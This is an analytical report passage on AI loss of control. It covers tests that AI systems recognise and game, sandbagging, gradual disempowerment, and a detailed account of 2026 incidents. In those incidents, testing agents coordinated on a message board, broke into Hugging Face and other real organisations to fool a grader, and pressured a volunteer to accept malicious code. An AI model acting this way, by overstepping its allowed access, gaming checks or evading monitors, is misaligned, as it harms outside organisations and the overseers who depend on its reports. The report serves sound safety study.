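Persistence weakens layered safeguards in a different way. Suppose there are three safeguards, each of which stops 99 attempts in 100. An accident has to get past all three at once, which happens once in a million attempts. A program that makes random attempts but keeps its progress needs about 100 attempts for each safeguard, or 300 in all, because the difficulty of the layers adds up instead of multiplying. The program doesn't have to understand the safeguards, as long as it keeps trying from where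 it left off. If every failure sent it back to the beginning, it would again need about a million attempts.

Persistence alone can defeat independent safeguards, but about 297 of those 300 attempts fail, and an alert operator could notice the failures. A system intelligent enough to predict which attempts would work might need only three, and would leave far fewer signs.

Security engineers already work with opponents of this kind. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) defines their problem as one in which "the Environment actively seeks to invalidate the System's assumptions". With a power-seeking AI, the opponent would be the system itself. According to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), if a fault would occur by chance only once in a million times, an attacker may still be able to exploit it every time. Past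 accident rates are therefore a poor guide to the risk of attack, and security engineers tend to plan for the worst case.

*Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (Eisenberg and Alderson, 2026) argues that engineers often confuse the analysis of risk, reliability, safety and adversaries. The paper treats these as four separate ways of finding a system's vulnerabilities and concludes that none finds them all. An AI company that estimated only how often its model makes mistakes could miss what the model might do deliberately.

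### Tests that a system can recognise

Carlsmith cites an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria studied the evolution of simulated organisms, small programs that copied themselves. Ofria wanted to limit how fast they multiplied. After each mutation, he measured the new organism's copying rate in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there, so they survived the test and then multiplied quickly outside it.

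The organisms had no plans and no idea that anyone was testing them. Ofria's rule deleted fast copiers that didn't react to the test and spared those that did, so these spread. Unreliable test results therefore require only a process that rewards passing the test and, separately, the behaviour the test is meant to prevent. The system being tested doesn't need to be highly intelligent, or even to represent a goal.

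The effect on the value of testing can be severe. Suppose one model in ten has a harmful aim, and a test catches 90% of these without ever failing a good model. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of having a harmful aim:

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

If harmful models recognise the test and behave well during it, the chance that a model is harmful stays at 10% after it passes. Repeating the test a thousand times makes no difference, whereas engineers learn more about a valve by testing it repeatedly.

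Intelligence matters because it affects how a system comes to behave differently in tests. Ofria's organisms needed many generations to do so, and his test deleted a great many of them. A system that understood the purpose of testing could behave well during its first test. Carlsmith also expects that, other things being equal, misaligned systems will get caught less often as they become better at predicting the consequences of their actions. A fall in recorded misbehaviour could therefore mean that models behave better or that they have become harder to catch.

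Experiments have shown early signs of this. Bengio and colleagues report that some models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. During one such test, OpenAI's o3 guessed that the question might be a test and then wrote, "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?"

### Repairs that don't last

When Ofria discovered what his organisms were doing, he randomised the inputs of the test environment so that they couldn't easily recognise it. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random, so that some of them got through the test. By contrast, the reactors that engineers modified after Chernobyl did not develop a new fault in response, and the Morris worm did not adapt to the programmers' repairs.

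Influenza does something similar when it evolves past the immunity people gained from an earlier vaccine. Training can have the same effect on an AI model. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising attempts to evade oversight reduces them without eliminating them, and can lead models to produce outputs that get past the monitor instead of doing what developers want. In all these cases, a process that generates variations and keeps the successful ones gets around the repair.

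A more intelligent system can find more alternatives when one method is blocked. A virus can get past a vaccine only through mutations that happen to arise. If programmers fixed the software flaw that a capable planner was using, it could look for a completely different kind of weakness, such as an employee who could be persuaded to give it a password.

People would also have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. Aviation became safe partly because engineers studied many crashes that each did limited damage. Carlsmith thinks a better comparison for power-seeking AI is an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone if it escaped. He argues that a building containing such a virus, unlike a bridge, should be able to withstand a nuclear attack. This comparison holds only for systems capable enough to keep and extend the power they gain. A weaker system that resisted shutdown clumsily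 would give engineers a useful warning.

### How strong is the evidence?

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) focus on resistance to correction because they think a system that resists is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. They graded 19 recent studies of eight properties that could contribute to resistance, such as deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment.

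They concluded that the evidence makes this kind of loss of control "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, while the only two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. No study did well on whether its results would hold in the real world. Perhaps no study of the most dangerous abilities ever will, because a fully realistic test of whether a model can escape would risk letting it escape.

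Uuk and colleagues' most surprising judgement is that situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge about itself, is "weakly implausible". Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Their findings differ partly because the studies measured different things. Uuk and colleagues doubt tests of self-knowledge because a model may have memorised the answers. But a model that has memorised what tests look like can still behave differently when it recognises one, so this doubt gives little reassurance to anyone who relies on tests.

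The 19 studies cover systems available up to mid-2025. They show that researchers can get these systems to resist and deceive under artificial conditions, but they provide little evidence of how often the more capable agents of 2026 would do so in ordinary use.

### Losing control to systems that never resist

When a system resists correction, the loss of control is *active*. In *passive* loss of control, according to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), people delegate important decisions to systems that are "too opaque, complex, or fast to allow for or incentivise meaningful oversight". Most research has concerned unintended active loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people could lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

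*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how passive loss of control might spread through a whole society. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but that a less visible reason matters more: these systems can't function without people. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas need wages, and can pay for it because an employer needs the customer's work. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

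If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge of decisions will lose business to firms that don't. Wages will shrink as a share of the economy, and so will the share of production aimed at what people want. Governments have historically needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to educate people and extend their rights. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do either. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take over, which would make them more dependent on it.

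People might not notice at first that they are losing control, because they could be getting richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share people control falls from all of it to a fifth. They have twice as much as before, although four-fifths of the economy now serves other purposes. If their share falls to a twentieth, they have half as much as they started with. Kulveit and colleagues call these stages relative and absolute disempowerment. They think the second could leave people unable to afford land, energy or food in an economy that looked prosperous.

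This scenario doesn't require any AI system to disobey. By the counterfactual test, replacing every misaligned system with a perfectly obedient one wouldn't prevent the outcome, because each firm would still gain by handing more decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Capability is still necessary, because no one has a reason to replace people until AI outperforms them. There is also a badly chosen objective, but it is the market's rather than any AI system's, since markets reward profit whether or not people benefit.

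In the scenario, companies that profit from AI would use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse. A society could therefore face organised opposition to correcting its course even if all its machines followed instructions.

The argument is weakest where it moves from dependence to permanent loss. Sienicki and Sienicki object that delegation does not disempower people as long as they can revise or reverse it. Voters might tax AI companies heavily or share out ownership of them while votes still count. Oil states are a rough comparison, since their governments also depend less on taxing workers. Many are autocratic, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while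 people slowly lose power. If progress stalled while employers still needed human workers for much of the economy, that loss of power would stall too.

Existing evidence shows dependence on a much smaller scale than a society that can't govern itself. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it for diagnosis. They also cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. People who have lost the skill to check a system would find it harder to catch one that worked against them, so passive loss of control could make the active kind more likely.

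### What AI can borrow from nuclear safety

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many concern weapons and treaties, while a newer group covers the regulation of nuclear power and other hazardous industries. Three proposals from this newer group seem useful for AI whether or not a system pursues its own goals.

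One proposal is to set acceptable levels of risk in advance and require developers to show that they stay below them. Nuclear engineers can calculate risk by estimating how often pumps and valves will fail and combining the figures. This method is harder to apply to an AI system that might look for gaps in its safeguards, because failure rates from ordinary operation would be misleading.

Incident reporting transfers more easily to AI. Hatz describes a proposal that AI developers decide beforehand which events they must report, so that they can't explain away an embarrassing one afterwards. Operators at Chernobyl might have benefited from a full account of the earlier accident at Leningrad. But reporting works only for incidents that somebody detects, so it would help least against a system that hid what it had done.

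The third proposal concerns liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares a reactor meltdown with a takeover by misaligned AI. It notes that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if poor security made it possible, and proposes applying the same principle to AI companies. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for a nuclear accident to the insurance available to the industry. The limit helps victims get compensation quickly, but it does not reduce the damage. Liability gives a company little extra reason to prevent a disaster that would cost far more than it could pay.

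Other features of nuclear safety have no good equivalent in AI. Engineers know the physics of a reactor well enough to calculate when it will become prompt critical. As Carlsmith points out, developers of machine-learning systems can often train a model to do something without understanding how it does it. Even people who fully understood how a model works might not be able to predict its plans if it were much more capable than they are.

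Reactors also need scarce material, and they stay where they were built. A burning reactor can spread contamination across a continent, but it can't set up a second reactor elsewhere. Makrehchi writes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences but not its physics, because models spread easily once released. Some of the works in Hatz's review propose controlling advanced chips as governments control uranium, since only a few companies can make them. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and controlling them does little about a trained model that has already leaked.

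Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences, partly because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. This is a reasonable argument for studying nuclear history, but not for copying nuclear institutions.

### Tool or agent?

People who expect AI to remain a tool have little reason to worry about resistance. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts for their views and identified two outlooks. One treats AI as a controllable tool, which people can simply turn off if it misbehaves. The other treats it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The following averages are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

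| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

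Field inferred the two outlooks from correlations between answers, which show that certain beliefs tend to go together but not that experts divide neatly into two camps. Respondents from industry leaned slightly towards two statements that belong to different outlooks: that AIs will be tools without goals, and that they will develop self-preservation drives.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks overstated. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

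The sample was small and probably unrepresentative. Field invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and only about 10% replied. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from the same fellowship programme that supported the survey. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests only seven of them answered these questions. The survey also predates the AI agent incidents of 2026, which may have changed some people's views.

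In the survey, Field gave each respondent one of four texts at random, including Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* and Joy's essay on self-copying technologies. Respondents rated Russell's the most convincing, but none had a clear effect on their opinions.

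## The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Within weeks, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in their own tests had also acted against real organisations. Researchers can now check the arguments about objectives, capability and containment against real events as well as thought experiments.

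Two accounts of the OpenAI case appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which came with a longer technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). These three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI did not pay them but could remove confidential details from their report.

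### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can hack. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and gave some of them enough computing time to run for days. To measure their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks. It intended the agents to work alone, with no internet access.

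Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its programs have no solution of the intended kind, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages in a software service that all the agents shared, and it used the service to ask for help. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

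The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

The board also let agents build on one another's work. Some coordinated hundreds of others, and agents could veto each other's plans. The agent that started the board was running low on computing time, so it gave its notes to a new agent with the same task. This kind of persistence weakens layered safeguards, because each new agent could build on the progress of earlier ones. On 11 July, after one agent showed it could get data out of Hugging Face, the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

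According to OpenAI, its agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The cybersecurity news site The Record reported that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, so the team used an open model on its own computers.

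### What the agents wrote about their reasons

The agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone. Within hours of starting the board, they had found a shortcut that produced the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic grader would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, but the agents spent days trying to fool it and broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how it worked.

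Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Many agents gave several reasons: 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The interest in the grader looks much like the reward-seeking measured in the o3 experiments, although here the agents were wrong about what the grader rewarded.

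Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." When an agent proposed e-mailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The first agent dropped the idea, but the attack continued.

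A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, and didn't look for one.

To help the others cheat, some agents ran experiments that would probably make their own attempts fail but might reveal something about the grader. One still had a very large budget of computing time, though it thought its attempt had probably failed already. It wrote that ending its run would forfeit its chance, but other agents urged it to go ahead, and it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Bostrom had allowed for such exceptions to self-preservation when he wrote that software with many copies may have little reason to protect any one of them.

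These quotations show what the agents wrote, which may not be what caused their behaviour. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to analyse them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the breakdown of motives, which they had little time to check.

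### Why the alarms did not stop it

OpenAI had several warnings before the breach:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
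| 4–6 July | The agents' activity made the shared service crash. Staff found that an intruder had taken control of it, and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A further alert prompted the investigation that uncovered the breach |

In June OpenAI's staff could observe the problem and had the power to stop it, but they didn't accurately understand what they were dealing with. The leaders who handled the crash in July didn't understand what the message board meant, and the team that had seen one in May had not made its importance clear to them. So the staff closed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests. Rebuilding the service erased the messages, but not anything the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model while agents were already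 using a message board, and its review found that training had sometimes rewarded unauthorised communication.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI already had a system that checks models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI has since made the system better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

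Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI did not constrain its agents for nearly two weeks, so the case plausibly meets the UN panel's definition. It doesn't meet Bengio and colleagues' stricter one, since OpenAI stopped the tests soon after it investigated the alert of 19 July. The attack had already faded by then. Many agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of the locked-out agents wrote that they would wait for access to return.

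### The AI Security Institute's tests

Between 25 and 28 July AISI had seven models attempt a hacking exercise 122 times in total. It deliberately gave them access to the internet, so they didn't need to escape from anything. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
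|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm and stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert.

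Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. The gap is less certain than it looks, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created. The models also differ in both ability and training, so the table can't show whether ability or training explains the gap.

AISI's findings also suggest that impossible tasks are not the only reason agents misbehave. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear unsolvable by permitted means, but in others the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly and still acted outside the permitted limits.

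### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. It eventually found four incidents in which versions of Claude had gained access to the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and attacked it.

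Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, before it had found the fourth case. The report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, on the grounds that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

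The company changed its mind largely because of experiments that come close to the counterfactual test. Researchers took the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, altered one thing, and let the model continue from there. If a false belief had caused the attack, better evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Researchers added such evidence at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in roughly 45% of replays with or without the evidence. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet made it abandon the original route.

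Another experiment added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. How well the reminder worked depended on how much the model had done since reading it:

| Model's turns since the reminder | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model's capability and basic task were the same in every row, but the rows differed in how strongly a recent instruction competed with the course the model was already on. Anthropic calls the underlying problems "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and found no sign that Claude was pursuing any goal beyond its exercise. One limitation is that the replays begin partway through a transcript, so the model may partly be continuing the behaviour it finds there.

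### Distorted intelligence

Commentators soon cited the incidents as evidence for rival diagnoses. Archer and Suhendra argue that they show the limits of AI's generality. Acemoglu blames "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. He thinks people confuse intelligence with autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, which even plants and insects have, whereas real intelligence is general and well adapted to its surroundings. He suspects that AI companies have instead trained models on narrow targets that leave out much of what people want, and that the agents did what they were trained to do. On this reading, the agents' behaviour came from flawed training more than from a will of their own.

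The economist Joshua Gans replied to Acemoglu on social media and collected their posts in October. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) argues that the choice is false because these are cases of "super AND distorted intelligence". Bostrom's paperclip machine is a very capable system with a badly specified objective, and such systems have always been the main concern of the literature on AI safety. Gans agrees with Acemoglu that the objectives come from people, since somebody always chooses what a model's training rewards.

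The events at OpenAI support Acemoglu's account of the objective. Hundreds of agents worked for days to satisfy a check that did not exist, which no sensible employee would do. OpenAI's review found that some of its training had rewarded cheating. Acemoglu also describes current AI as "a brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more from it. OpenAI did find that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had harder tasks and did more reasoning.

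The agents did damage because so much of what they attempted worked, which makes them unlike a house of cards, which is harmless when it falls. They found previously unknown security flaws and organised themselves well enough to use them. They also looked for ways around barriers, which a car with faulty brakes doesn't do, and had a new message board within about a day of the tests restarting. Gans's description therefore fits the breach better. Part of the disagreement is over words, because Acemoglu's definition of intelligence includes adapting well. If intelligence is the ability to find effective means to an end, the agents were very intelligent.

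Acemoglu also asks whose objectives AI should serve, given that the leaders of AI companies have different interests from workers or people in poorer countries. This question matters for many uses of AI, but less for this breach, which neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face wanted and which didn't even improve the agents' scores.

The two economists disagree more sharply about what to do. Acemoglu would limit where people use AI, while Gans worries that such limits would prevent useful experiments.

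### Blocked goals and available means

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) borrows an explanation from criminology. It calls the agents "deviant" rather than "criminal" because a crime normally requires intent. In 1938 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that when a society stresses a goal more than the legitimate ways of reaching it, some people find their own ways. Merton called this innovation, which can be good or bad. Later criminologists added that people can take an illegitimate route only if one is available to them.

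Lemieux and Abouzeid see the same pattern in the AI incidents. An agent had a goal, found the permitted route blocked, and used another that was available. A safe stop would also have been an innovation in this sense. Whether harm followed depended on the means the agent chose and the controls around it. Some of their 18 cases happened outside of hacking tests. As early as March, agents given ordinary requests for data looked for weaknesses in public data providers' websites when the normal way of getting the data failed. These cases are evidence that agents can behave like this without being told to hack.

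The theory explains why the unsolved tasks dominated OpenAI's message board, but it explains less well why most agents with blocked goals never used the board. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly among them, about 4,400 would have had one of the 198 unsolved tasks, well over three times the number that used the board. Some may have had too little time to find it. AISI's runs also show that agents sometimes go out of bounds when the permitted route is open. A blocked goal therefore makes going out of bounds more likely, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

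Lemieux and Abouzeid ask only whether theories about people can sensibly be applied to AI agents, and don't claim to have tested causes. They conclude that the most useful theories are about opportunities and controls, which require no assumptions about what a machine feels or wants.

### Applying the counterfactual test

Whether the same models would have broken into Hugging Face with a different objective depends partly on what counts as the objective. If it means the task, the breach would probably have been much less likely if every task had been solvable, since agents rarely discussed the solvable ones. If it also includes the instructions that come with the task, a later OpenAI experiment provides some evidence. OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and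 surrounding software that customers get. This suggests that a model with the same abilities can behave very differently, although the experiment changed the instructions and the software together, and OpenAI calls its results preliminary.

The objective could also mean the tendencies that a model acquired in training, but the evidence about these is much weaker. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced OpenAI's research model, and some of them earned rewards. Those rewards are a plausible cause of the breach, but nobody has trained the same model without them to compare, and the independent investigation did not cover training. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause.

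No one has repeated the OpenAI test with weaker models and the same objective. We can still reasonably infer that much weaker agents would have failed, because they would have had to find unknown security flaws to reach the internet. The group's capability also depended on the number of copies. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long time to work. Tens of thousands of equally intelligent agents that could not communicate might therefore have been much less dangerous.

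How much capability an agent needs to cause harm depends on its surroundings. Claude used only basic hacking techniques in the first three incidents that Anthropic reported, because nothing blocked its access to the internet. More advanced models don't always behave worse. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models correctly wrote each time that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

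Agents with no route to the internet could not have reached Hugging Face, whatever their goals or intelligence. Anthropic likewise believes that its incidents would not have happened if its tests had been isolated as it intended. But this is close to saying that containment works when agents can't escape it, and whether they can escape depends on how capable they are. OpenAI had tested its isolation and thought it was sound. It failed against this model, though it would have held against an earlier one.

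Monitoring has a similar weakness. When Anthropic ran its monitors on the old transcripts, one that reads the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

On the available evidence, the breach of Hugging Face probably needed all three of Bengio's conditions: a misaligned goal, enough capability and a permissive environment. The evidence doesn't show which condition best explains why some agents cause incidents and others don't, because when an agent tries to break out and fails, there is usually nothing to disclose. Nearly every publicised incident therefore involves failed containment. This would be true whether containment failures were common and dangerous goals rare, or the other way round. Of the three organisations, only AISI reports how many comparable runs went as intended (112 out of 122).

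Disclosure is also mostly voluntary. The technology newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail. Hugging Face had noticed its intruder, but the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs, and might never have known if Anthropic hadn't searched its own records. In May, according to the news site The Decoder, METR had already used confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

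Outside researchers could answer some of the open questions by rerunning the models with one factor changed, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with OpenAI's research model because the company had locked it away after the breach. METR has since agreed with Anthropic to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

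## What each diagnosis implies for safeguards

In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Engineers could respond to such an escape by building a stronger sandbox, retraining the model so that it doesn't try to leave, or holding back more capable models. Each response corresponds to one of the three diagnoses and has weaknesses.

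### Limiting capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more lasting limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit.

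Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their main reason for a limit: even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is close to the gorilla argument, in which a large enough difference in ability is dangerous whatever the more able party wants. A limit would keep AI systems within the range where people can still check what the systems are doing. Marklund and colleagues' theorem gives the idea some support by showing that a flawed objective can be useful under a suitable limit, but it doesn't show where to set that limit.

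Altman and Brockman don't say either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they also don't say who would check that companies obey the rules or what would happen to one that didn't. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

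### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a system to predict a very large body of data.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and we look up the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next token (a word or part of a word). We do this for every token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. If a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%, the average would be:

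(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.92

This average is the *log-perplexity*, also called the *pretraining loss* because it measures a model after it has learned to predict text but before reinforcement learning. The perplexity is e<sup>0.92</sup>, or about 2.5, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. A lower score is better.

OpenAI tests its models on code from its own codebase that they weren't trained on. GPT-4o scored 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732. These scores mean that the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, 47% and 48%. Pachocki predicts that further transformative capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50% (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He admits that he doesn't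 know what those capabilities will be. He wants companies to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

There may not be much time to agree on one. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, it would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months instead of almost a year and a half. The acceleration may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it, and that OpenAI admits it tested its models on only a small amount of code.

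Perplexity has advantages as a warning sign. It summarizes a wide range of abilities in one number, and it saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model may learn to exploit its grader.

Comparing companies' average loss per token takes care, because they divide text into tokens differently. If two models have the same total loss of 12 on a passage, but one divides it into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their averages are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for, and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would largely correct it.

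### Kaplan's reply

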